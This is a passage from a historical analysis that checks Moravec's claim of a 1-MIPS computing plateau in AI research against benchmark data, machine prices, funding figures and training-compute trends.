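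But the 40 MIPS was not such a poor result for a machine of that size. A full CM-2 had a peak of 2,500 MIPS, so 4,096 processors had a peak of

2,500 ÷ 16 = 156 MIPS

and Moravec got about a quarter of it. Even a perfectly suited program could have run only eight times as fast as his workstation. At the same efficiency, a full machine would have given him 640 MIPS, though moving data around a larger machine might have lowered that.

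In 1987, when the CM-2 came out, a typical Sun-3 ran at about 2 MIPS, so 40 MIPS would have been twenty times as fast as a researcher's own computer. By 1992 workstations had closed most of that gap. Moravec's trial shows that a small Connection Machine was a bad bargain after the plateau had ended, but not whether it was one during the plateau's last years.

He also said that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories, such as the one at SRI, "got very little use". He was at the company that made them, so he was well placed to hear about this. The other evidence suggests why it might be true but doesn't confirm it. Schreiber notes that at most four people could use a CM-2 at once and that programmers needed the machine itself to debug their programs. GAO found that system software for machines of this type was too primitive to make them useful. But Schreiber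 also called the design a breakthrough and thought programming it was essentially no harder than programming an ordinary computer. None of these sources gives hours of use for an AI laboratory's machine, as SUMEX-AIM's records do for its PDP-10. The vision papers from MIT show that at least one laboratory made good use of its Connection Machine.

Hanson was right about the largest accessible machine. From 1986, at least one leading AI laboratory had a computer with a peak speed of 1,000 MIPS or more. Even if its programs reached only a tenth of that, they would still have run at 100 MIPS, far above the one-MIPS plateau. But few people could use the machine, and it reached these speeds only on problems that could be divided into thousands of similar pieces.

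### Speech understanding, C.mmp and Warp

Some AI researchers had planned for much faster computers long before the Connection Machine. In 1971 a study group led by Newell set the goals for a five-year speech-understanding project funded by the Defense Department. The program was to understand sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary in a few times real time, on an assumed machine of 100 MIPS. That was 150 to 500 times as fast as the KA10s of the time, which ran at 0.2 to 0.65 MIPS. Even the CDC 7600 ran at only about 26 MIPS.

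Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, the most successful of the project's programs, needed roughly 30 million instructions for each second of speech. A 100-MIPS machine could have kept up with the speaker, while a KA10 would have taken about 45 seconds to two and a half minutes to process each second of speech. Researchers could test their ideas on a KA10 by waiting, but nobody could have held a conversation with it.

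Carnegie Mellon's C.mmp, from the same decade, joined sixteen PDP-11 minicomputers to a shared memory. Each ran at less than 1 MIPS, so all sixteen together fell far short of the 100 MIPS assumed in the speech plan. A program gained from the extra processors only if its author could divide the work among them.

In the 1980s DARPA funded Carnegie Mellon's Warp as well as the Connection Machine. Warp had ten fast processors in a row, each passing its results to the next, and a peak speed of 100 million floating-point operations a second. It suited vision programs, which often apply the same steps to every part of an image, and the university's vision researchers used it for this work.

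Moravec thought that much of the effort on special machines for vision was wasted. He told Hanson that the hardware and compilers usually took about five years to work well enough, and that by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money. The rate of improvement in the 1980s makes this plausible. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, it falls tenfold in five years. If it halves every 13 months, as it did for workstations from 1986 to 1989, it falls about 24-fold. A special machine therefore had to start with 10 to 24 times more computing power per dollar to break even by the time it was ready.

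He preferred to borrow idle workstations. He had run learning programs on a few dozen at once, "for weeks over some holiday periods", and said that many others had done the same. Thirty 20-MIPS workstations running for two weeks would carry out about 730 trillion instructions, as many as a 1-MIPS KL10 would in about 3,400 weekends of sole use. Borrowing worked for learning programs that could run in separate pieces, but it was impractical for routinely controlling a robot because owners complained when their machines slowed down.

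### Lisp on a Cray

A Cray-1 ran TAK in 0.048 seconds, about twelve times as fast as Stanford's KL10. That is a surprisingly small lead for a computer that Moravec rates at 150 MIPS. However, the two machines ran different Lisp systems. According to *Takeuchi function of various types*, the Cray was 22 times as fast as a DECsystem-20 (DEC-20) when both ran Portable Standard Lisp.

Larger programs better show how useful a supercomputer was for AI. *The Implementation and Optimization of Portable Standard LISP for the Cray* (Anderson, Kessler and Galway, 1986) reports times for six of Gabriel's benchmarks and for REDUCE, an algebra program.

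| Program | Cray, seconds | IBM 3081, seconds | DEC-20, seconds | VAX-11/780, seconds | Cray's speed (VAX = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOYER (theorem proving) | 2.4 | 4.6 | 23.6 | 41.3 | 17 |
| BROWSE (pattern matching) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 28.7 | 50.3 | 8 |
| DESTRUCT (changing lists) | 0.3 | – | 2.4 | 3.9 | 13 |
| STAK (function calls) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 7 |
| PUZZLE (a game) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 20 |
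| TRIANG (a board game) | 12.7 | 25.4 | 86.9 | 212.2 | 17 |
| REDUCE (algebra) | 3.0 | – | 25.0 | 60.0 | 20 |

The original table gives the benchmark times in milliseconds, but they must be in seconds, because the BOYER times for the VAX and DEC-20 match Gabriel's, which are in seconds.

The Cray therefore ran Lisp at 7 to 20 VAX MIPS, about a tenth of Moravec's rating. Slow memory access was a large part of the reason. Reading a value from memory took about 14 times as long as reading it from a register, compared with about 4 times on ordinary computers, and Lisp programs spend most of their time following addresses through memory. The Cray's hardware for processing long rows of numbers barely helped these programs. Anderson and colleagues gained about 25 percent by keeping heavily used data in other registers, and expected more from further tuning. An IBM 3081, a large business mainframe,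 took about twice as long as the Cray on most of the programs and was almost as fast on BROWSE.

A Cray would have been poor value for an AI group. A supercomputer cost about $10 million, enough for a hundred VAXes at $100,000 each, but it ran one Lisp program only 7 to 20 times as fast as a single VAX. Pooling the field's money would have helped far less with Lisp than Moravec's hundredfold estimate suggests.

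In 1986 the sites running this Lisp on a Cray were Los Alamos, the fusion research computer centre at Livermore, an air force base and a supercomputer centre at the University of Illinois. None was an AI laboratory. The TAK time shows that a Cray could run Lisp, but not that AI researchers could regularly use one. Stanford and Livermore also wrote a Lisp for another supercomputer, the S-1, but it was "never completely functional", according to documentation from the Lisp company Franz.

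### Chess machines

Chess programmers were the main exception to the plateau because they had access to supercomputers. Moravec lists IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel among the companies that sponsored them from 1960 onwards for the free publicity a winning machine would bring. He told Hanson that the Control Data and Cray computers used for chess were being tested before they went to the weapons laboratories. A chess team could therefore use one of the world's fastest computers for a tournament without owning it or having daily access to it.

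Other teams built special hardware. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of AT&T's Bell Labs built Belle, whose circuits were laid out like a chessboard and could find all the legal moves in a position at once. Students at Carnegie Mellon put similar circuits on chips for Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Moravec converts Deep Blue's chess speed into MIPS by asking how fast an ordinary computer would have to be to examine as many positions:

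200 million positions per second × 16,000 instructions per position = 3.2 trillion instructions per second

That is 3.2 million MIPS, which he rounds to 3 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the figure of 16,000 instructions. He describes this as the average for chess programs on general-purpose computers but cites no measurement. If a program needed only 1,600 instructions, Deep Blue would be equivalent to 320,000 MIPS.

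Another figure in the same paper suggests that 16,000 may be too high. Moravec says that over forty years, chess machines came to explore ten million times as many sequences of moves. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so the early programs would have examined 20. The IBM 704, which ran Bernstein's chess program in 1958, did about 42,000 to 54,000 instructions a second, so each position would have taken 2,100 to 2,700 instructions. By that count, Deep Blue was equivalent to about half a million MIPS. This is only a rough check, because ten million is a round number and early programs worked differently from later ones.

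The estimate could also be too low. Deep Blue's chips evaluated each position with special circuits that checked many features at once. A program that reproduced the whole evaluation might need more instructions per position than an average chess program. A fair range for Deep Blue is therefore a few hundred thousand to several million MIPS.

The uncertainty about Deep Blue's speed matters for Moravec's estimate of the brain. He argues that Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS he gives to a human, and that Kasparov could plausibly use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. If Deep Blue ran at half a million MIPS, the fraction would be one two-hundredth, and its match with Kasparov's supposed efficiency would look less convincing. The uncertainty matters much less for the plateau, because even 300,000 MIPS is 600 times the 500 MIPS he gives for AI programs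 in 1998.

Moravec puts Deep Blue's power at only a thousand MIPS for work other than chess, about a three-thousandth of its chess rating. For a task such as steering a robot, the 1997 machine had twice the power he gives for ordinary AI programs in 1998.

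## The plateau recounted per person, per program and per dollar

Few AI researchers ever ran a program on a Connection Machine or a Cray, so the largest machines need to be compared with the ordinary ones on a single scale. The KL10 is a good reference point because it ran at about 1.5 VAX MIPS in Lisp tests. It was 3.5 to 5 times as fast as a KA10, which puts the KA10 at about 0.4 MIPS. The PDP-6 was about half as fast as the KA10, or about 0.2 MIPS.

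| Measure | 1965 | 1975 | 1985 | 1990 | Growth, 1965–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine speed, MIPS | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 0.4 (0.2–0.65) | 1 (0.6–2.8) | 5 (2–10) | 25-fold |
| Personal share, MIPS | 0.04 (0.01–0.2) | 0.08 (0.04–0.25) | 1 (0.2–2.8) | 5 (2–10) | 125-fold |
| Largest run, billion instructions | 43 (9–90) | 86 (17–140) | 1,200 (200–3,400) | 6,000 (1,000–180,000) | 140-fold |
| Largest accessible machine, MIPS | 0.3 (0.2–0.4) | 2 (1.3–3.5) | 100 (20–1,000) | 600 (40–2,500) | 2,000-fold |
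| Memory for one program, MB | 0.1 (0.07–0.15) | 0.35 (0.1–1.1) | 3 (1–16) | 8 (4–16) | 80-fold |

The ranges are judgements about how far off each estimate could plausibly be, not statistical error bars.

### The arithmetic behind each row

The machine speeds for 1965, 1975 and 1985 are those of a PDP-6, a KA10 and a VAX, which is 1 MIPS by definition. In 1990 laboratories had a mixture of Sun-3s at 2 or 3 MIPS and new workstations at 10, so the figure for that year is the geometric mean of 2 and 10, about 4.5, rounded to 5. If the 1965 and 1990 figures are each uncertain by a factor of two, the true growth could be from about 6-fold to 100-fold.

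Personal share in 1965 is the weakest figure in the table, because it rests on no load records from that year. MIT's timesharing system had room for 32 users. At SUMEX-AIM ten years later, one program was ready to run for every four or five jobs logged in. Applying that ratio to an IBM 7094 of about 0.3 MIPS gives

0.3 ÷ (32 ÷ 4.5) = 0.04 MIPS

A PDP-6 with a load average of 5 gives the same figure, but a researcher who had the PDP-6 alone got five times as much. For 1975 the table assumes a KA10 with a load of 5, which gives a share of 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.08 MIPS. The share was half that at BBN's early-afternoon load of 9.5 and about three times as much on SUMEX-AIM's faster KI10.

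The 1985 figure is for someone with a personal machine. Many people still shared a computer that year, and a VAX with five active programs gave each user 0.2 MIPS. That was only two or three times what they had in 1975, while the computing power available to a colleague with a Lisp machine had risen more than tenfold.

The largest run for 1965 and 1975 is a 60-hour weekend with sole use of the shared machine. For 1985 and 1990, it is two weeks on a workstation while its owner is away.

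| Year | Time | Speed, MIPS | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 60 hours | 0.2 | 43 billion |
| 1975 | 60 hours | 0.4 | 86 billion |
| 1985 | 336 hours | 1 | 1.2 trillion |
| 1990 | 336 hours | 5 | 6.0 trillion |

Faster processors therefore account for a factor of 25 in the 140-fold growth, and longer runs account for a factor of 5.6. The low ends of the ranges for 1965 and 1975 assume a single 12-hour overnight run, because the machine may not have been able to run longer without crashing. The high end for 1990 assumes thirty borrowed workstations.

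The largest accessible machine in 1965 was the IBM 7094. The best candidates for 1975 are a new KL10 and the big machines at IBM's own laboratories. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, describes a program that ran on one of the IBM machines. James and Janet Baker, who later founded the speech-recognition company Dragon Systems, joined IBM in 1975 and wrote a program that recognised continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary. The program took about an hour to decode one sentence on a System/370. If the machine was a 370/165, which Lias rated at 1.9 MIPS, each sentence took about 7 billion instructions, or five hours on a KA10.

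Chess programs were about to run on much faster computers than these. The program that won the Minnesota Open in 1977 ran on a Cyber-176, which was in the same class as the CDC 7600, at roughly 26 MIPS. If the Cyber-176 was 20 times as fast as any machine used for chess before, the fastest earlier machine ran at about 1.3 MIPS.

The figure of 100 MIPS for 1985 assumes that programs ran at a tenth of the peak speed of the first Connection Machine, which reached its first customer in 1986. The figure of 600 MIPS for 1990 assumes a full CM-2 running at a quarter of its peak speed, the efficiency Moravec got on a much smaller CM-2. Either figure could be several times too high or too low, but even the low figure for 1990 is a hundred times the 1965 speed.

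### Which rows were flat

No measure in the table stayed flat for the whole period. Machine speed came closest, rising fivefold in the twenty years to 1985, or about 8 percent a year, but it then rose fivefold again in five years. Between 1965 and 1975, machine speed, personal share and largest run all doubled, which is within the error of the ratings. A researcher who kept using a KA10 through that decade saw a plateau on all three measures, while other people got faster machines.

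Machine speed and computing power per person diverged after 1975. Over the next ten years, machine speed rose by a factor of 2.5, while the computing power available to someone who moved from a timeshared PDP-10 to a personal machine rose by a factor of about twelve, a gain that a chart of machine speeds doesn't show.

Memory per researcher rose too. The PDP-6 in the table has 16K words, or 0.07 MB, and an IBM 7094 program had twice that. In 1975 a large program on SUMEX-AIM could occupy 150 pages of memory, or 0.35 MB. A Sun-2 had 3 MB for one person, and a typical SPARCstation 1 had 8 MB.

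This is hard to reconcile with the plateau, because Moravec argues in the 1998 paper that memory and speed grow together. He divides a computer's memory by its speed to get a "time constant", roughly the time the machine takes to run through its memory once. One megabyte per MIPS gives one second. He thinks this ratio has stayed the same throughout the history of computing because customers keep asking whether the next dollar is better spent on speed or memory. The machines in the table roughly fit the rule, with time constants of about a third of a second for the PDP-6, three to five seconds for a Sun-2 and just under one second for a SPARCstation 1. If the rule holds, an 80-fold rise in memory per person should have come with a similar rise in speed per person, and the personal-share row shows one.

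The rule can fail for years at a time, though. Moravec's own example is the Macintosh, which stayed at half a MIPS while its memory grew from an eighth of a megabyte to four. He calls the four-megabyte model "intolerably slow".

### The typical computer did not get much faster either

Moravec's hundred-thousandfold improvement is in computing per dollar. Nordhaus averages several systems from each decade to construct a representative computer, which is a better comparison for the speed of a single machine.

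| Year | Speed, MIPS | Memory, MB | Price, 1998 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.11 | 0.05 | $3,720,000 |
| 1970 | 0.47 | 1.3 | $675,000 |
| 1980 | 0.47 | 0.3 | $18,600 |
| 1990 | 12.5 | 3.7 | $5,690 |

The representative computer was no faster in 1980 than in 1970, but it was 36 times cheaper. Over the thirty years, its speed rose 118-fold and its price fell 654-fold, so speed per dollar rose about 77,000-fold. For computer users in general, most of the improvement therefore came from lower prices.

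The computers used for AI research went from 0.2 MIPS in 1960, if we start with an IBM 7090, to about 5 MIPS in 1990. That is a 25-fold rise, compared with 118-fold for the representative computer, so AI's machines lagged by a factor of about five, not thousands. A group still using an IBM 709 in 1960, at about 0.035 MIPS on the same scale, would have seen a 140-fold rise and no lag.

A change in the kind of machine being averaged weakens the comparison and partly explains the flat decade. The representative machines of 1960 and 1970 are mainframes and minicomputers, while those of 1980 and 1990 are built around microprocessors. But AI laboratories made much the same change, and Moravec's chart reflects it.

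### Does the price of a machine explain the plateau?

Moravec's explanation is that budgets per machine fell as fast as computing got cheaper. As arithmetic, it is

change in machine speed = gain in MIPS per dollar ÷ fall in price per machine

If computing per dollar rose a hundred-thousandfold, as Moravec estimates, and the price of a machine fell from $10 million to $1,000, then speed rose tenfold. With the $10,000 workstation that AI researchers used in 1990, the rise is a hundredfold. In a later caption, in *AI's Sudden Boil*, the price falls from millions of dollars to a few thousand. That is roughly a thousandfold drop, which would also imply about a hundredfold rise in speed, yet the same caption gives the power available to programs as "an almost constant 1 MIPS".

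Nordhaus's price trend gives nearly the same gain per dollar as Moravec's figures. He fits a separate rate of decline to each decade, and from 1960 to 1990 the cost of computation falls by a factor of about 86,000. His table labels these rates as average annual percentages, but they match the logarithmic slopes in his regression. Compounding them as ordinary percentages would give a factor of 8 million. His representative machines, with running costs included, give a factor of 71,500. The agreement with Moravec is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nordhaus started from Moravec's data and found that ratings of early machines could differ by a factor of three.

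The two trends differ in timing. Nordhaus estimates that computing became only 7 times cheaper over the 1960s, while Moravec's two-year doubling implies 32 times. For the 1980s, Nordhaus estimates 560 times, while Moravec's eighteen-month doubling implies 100 times. The timing matters because the explanation of the plateau has to work at each step, not only over the whole period. The next table applies both trends to the prices in Moravec's book chapter, with steps at 1965, 1975, 1982 and 1988.

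| Step | Fall in price | Gain per dollar, Moravec | Implied change in speed | Gain per dollar, Nordhaus | Implied change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–75 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 1975–82 | 10 | 14 | 1.4 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 1982–88 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Whole period | 1,000 | 7,300 | 7.3 | 9,400 | 9.4 |

On either trend, machines should have become seven to nine times as fast between 1965 and 1988. They actually became about 10 to 15 times as fast, going from 0.2 MIPS to the 2 or 3 MIPS of a typical Sun-3. The explanation therefore predicts the rise in speed quite well, but it predicts slow growth, not a standstill. Nordhaus's version also correctly places most of the growth in the 1980s.

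The first step of this argument is weak, because the prices of the machines AI groups bought did not fall tenfold between 1965 and 1975. The tenfold drop came earlier, between the IBM 7090 of 1960 ($14.2 million in 1997 dollars) and the PDP-6 of 1964 ($1.4 million). After that, a KA10 cost $2.2 million and a KL10 $1.3 million. A laboratory that bought a PDP-6 in 1964 and a KL10 in 1975 paid about the same for each and got a processor seven or eight times as fast. Falling budgets per machine therefore cannot explain a flat stretch in those years. The better explanation is that many laboratories kept a KA10 for eight years or more. This may well have been for lack of money, but in that case the shortage led them to buy machines less often rather than to buy cheaper ones.

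### Spending per researcher

The price of a machine is also a poor measure of what a laboratory spent on each person. Stanford's AI Laboratory had about 60 terminals in 1973. Dividing the $2.2 million price of a KA10 among them gives $37,000 a terminal in 1997 dollars. In 1980 Fahlman advised planning on $50,000 to $70,000 of equipment per researcher, or about $100,000 to $140,000 in 1997 dollars. A SPARCstation 1 with disks and a tape drive cost $13,595 in 1989, or about $18,000 in 1997 dollars. These amounts rose and then fell, all within a factor of eight, while the price of a machine fell more than a hundredfold from the KA10 to the SPARCstation.

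Processor speed per terminal therefore rose about 1,500-fold, from less than 0.007 MIPS on a 0.4 MIPS KA10 shared among 60 terminals to 10 MIPS on a SPARCstation. Researchers noticed a smaller gain, because anyone who needed the shared processor got perhaps a fifth of it rather than a sixtieth. Moving to personal machines meant paying for processors that sat idle most of the time. In the year to April 1980, SUMEX-AIM's two processors were busy 44 percent of the time. A workstation used for 2,000 hours a year, the figure Nordhaus assumes in his cost estimates, is busy at most 23 percent of the time.

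### Whether the money fell or was spread more thinly

In his book, Moravec writes that the number of AI computers rose "as funding decreased". The National Research Council's history supports this only for some groups and some years.

Large-scale funding began in 1962, when DARPA, then called ARPA, set up an office for computing research. MIT's Project MAC, which paid for much of the work on timesharing, had $2.3 million a year and gave roughly a third of it, about $770,000, to AI. A CDC 6600 cost $5 million, which would have taken six and a half years of MIT's AI money.

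He dates the decline to about 1970, with the end of the Vietnam war. A 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, limited the Defense Department's basic research to work of direct use to the military, and DARPA began to ask for interim reports and tangible results. But according to the National Research Council, DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much". From 1971 DARPA also committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding.

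Inflation and cuts to robotics make Moravec's account more plausible than this suggests. US consumer prices roughly doubled during the 1970s, so a grant that stayed level in dollars lost about half its value by the end of the decade. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI that singled out robotics for criticism, and an American panel then raised some of the same questions. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. Moravec, who was working on a robot vehicle at Stanford, could easily have believed that funding was shrinking.

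In the 1980s the story is wrong. The history reproduces figures for all federal spending on AI research.

| Million dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Strategic Computing | 57 | 94 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| With Strategic Computing | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

Spending rose 2.6-fold in four years, or about 2.3-fold after inflation, and totalled just over $1 billion across the five years. This is hard to reconcile with the "few millions" over several decades that Moravec mentioned to Hanson. University laboratories received less of the increase than the totals suggest, because about 60 percent of the Strategic Computing money went to industry, much of it to established defence contractors. Still, DARPA's spending on basic AI research doubled from $22 million in 1984 to $44 million in 1987, then fell to $36 million.

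So Moravec's other explanation, dilution, fits the 1980s much better. Enrolments at the main AI centres had been growing since the 1960s, but machine counts show the spread more clearly. If AI groups had four of Digital's 23 PDP-6s, their combined speed was 0.8 MIPS. By 1988 manufacturers had made perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines. Most went to companies, but if only one in ten was doing AI research, at 1 MIPS each, they totalled 700 MIPS. The field's combined computing power had risen almost a thousandfold, almost entirely because there were more machines. The four and the one in ten are both guesses, but if each were wrong by a factor of five, the rise would still be at least 35-fold.

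### The computation used to train learning programs

Separate research estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train well-known learning programs, which adjust themselves based on examples. These estimates count total work rather than speed, so they come closest to measuring the largest run.

The computation used to train AI systems appears not to have plateaued. An addendum to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which extends the analysis back to 1959, reports that training computation doubled about every two years until 2012 and that AI winters, the periods when interest and funding dropped, had only "a small effect". *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) puts the doubling time from 1952 to 2010 at 21.3 months, with a 95 percent range of 17 to 29 months. At that rate, training computation would grow about 120,000-fold over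 thirty years, almost exactly Moravec's figure for computing in general.

The evidence for the years in question is very thin. OpenAI's addendum rests on ten papers, and its estimates are meant to be right only to within a factor of ten. Sevilla and colleagues have 19 systems for the whole 58 years. Ten of these set a record for computation when they appeared, but none of the ten falls between 1959 and NetTalk, a program of the late 1980s that learned to pronounce English text, so at most nine systems date from 1960 to 1985. The early estimates also vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a current version of such data, lists 690,000 operations for the Perceptron of 1957 and nearly 900 times as many, 600 million, for a 1959 program that learned to read Morse code. The fitted trend does not reach 600 million until about 1977. Epoch AI labels each estimate by its likely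 error, and the least certain could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction.

The trend could also rise without faster machines, because early learning programs used so little of the available computer time. If each operation counts as one instruction, the fitted line corresponds to about three seconds on an IBM 7090 in 1960, ten minutes on a KA10 in 1975 and five hours on a 5-MIPS workstation in 1990. Researchers could follow the trend for decades mainly by running programs longer. Epoch AI finds that growth since 2010 has been a factor of 4.4 a year, a doubling every five or six months, and has come mostly from higher spending instead.

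No system in the data beat the 1959 figure of 600 million operations for almost thirty years, though researchers had enough computing power to do so at any time in the 1970s. A KA10 could have done that many operations in about 25 minutes at one instruction each, or in four hours at ten. Most AI work of the period did not involve programs that learn, so this long gap reflects what people chose to study more than a plateau in what their computers could do.
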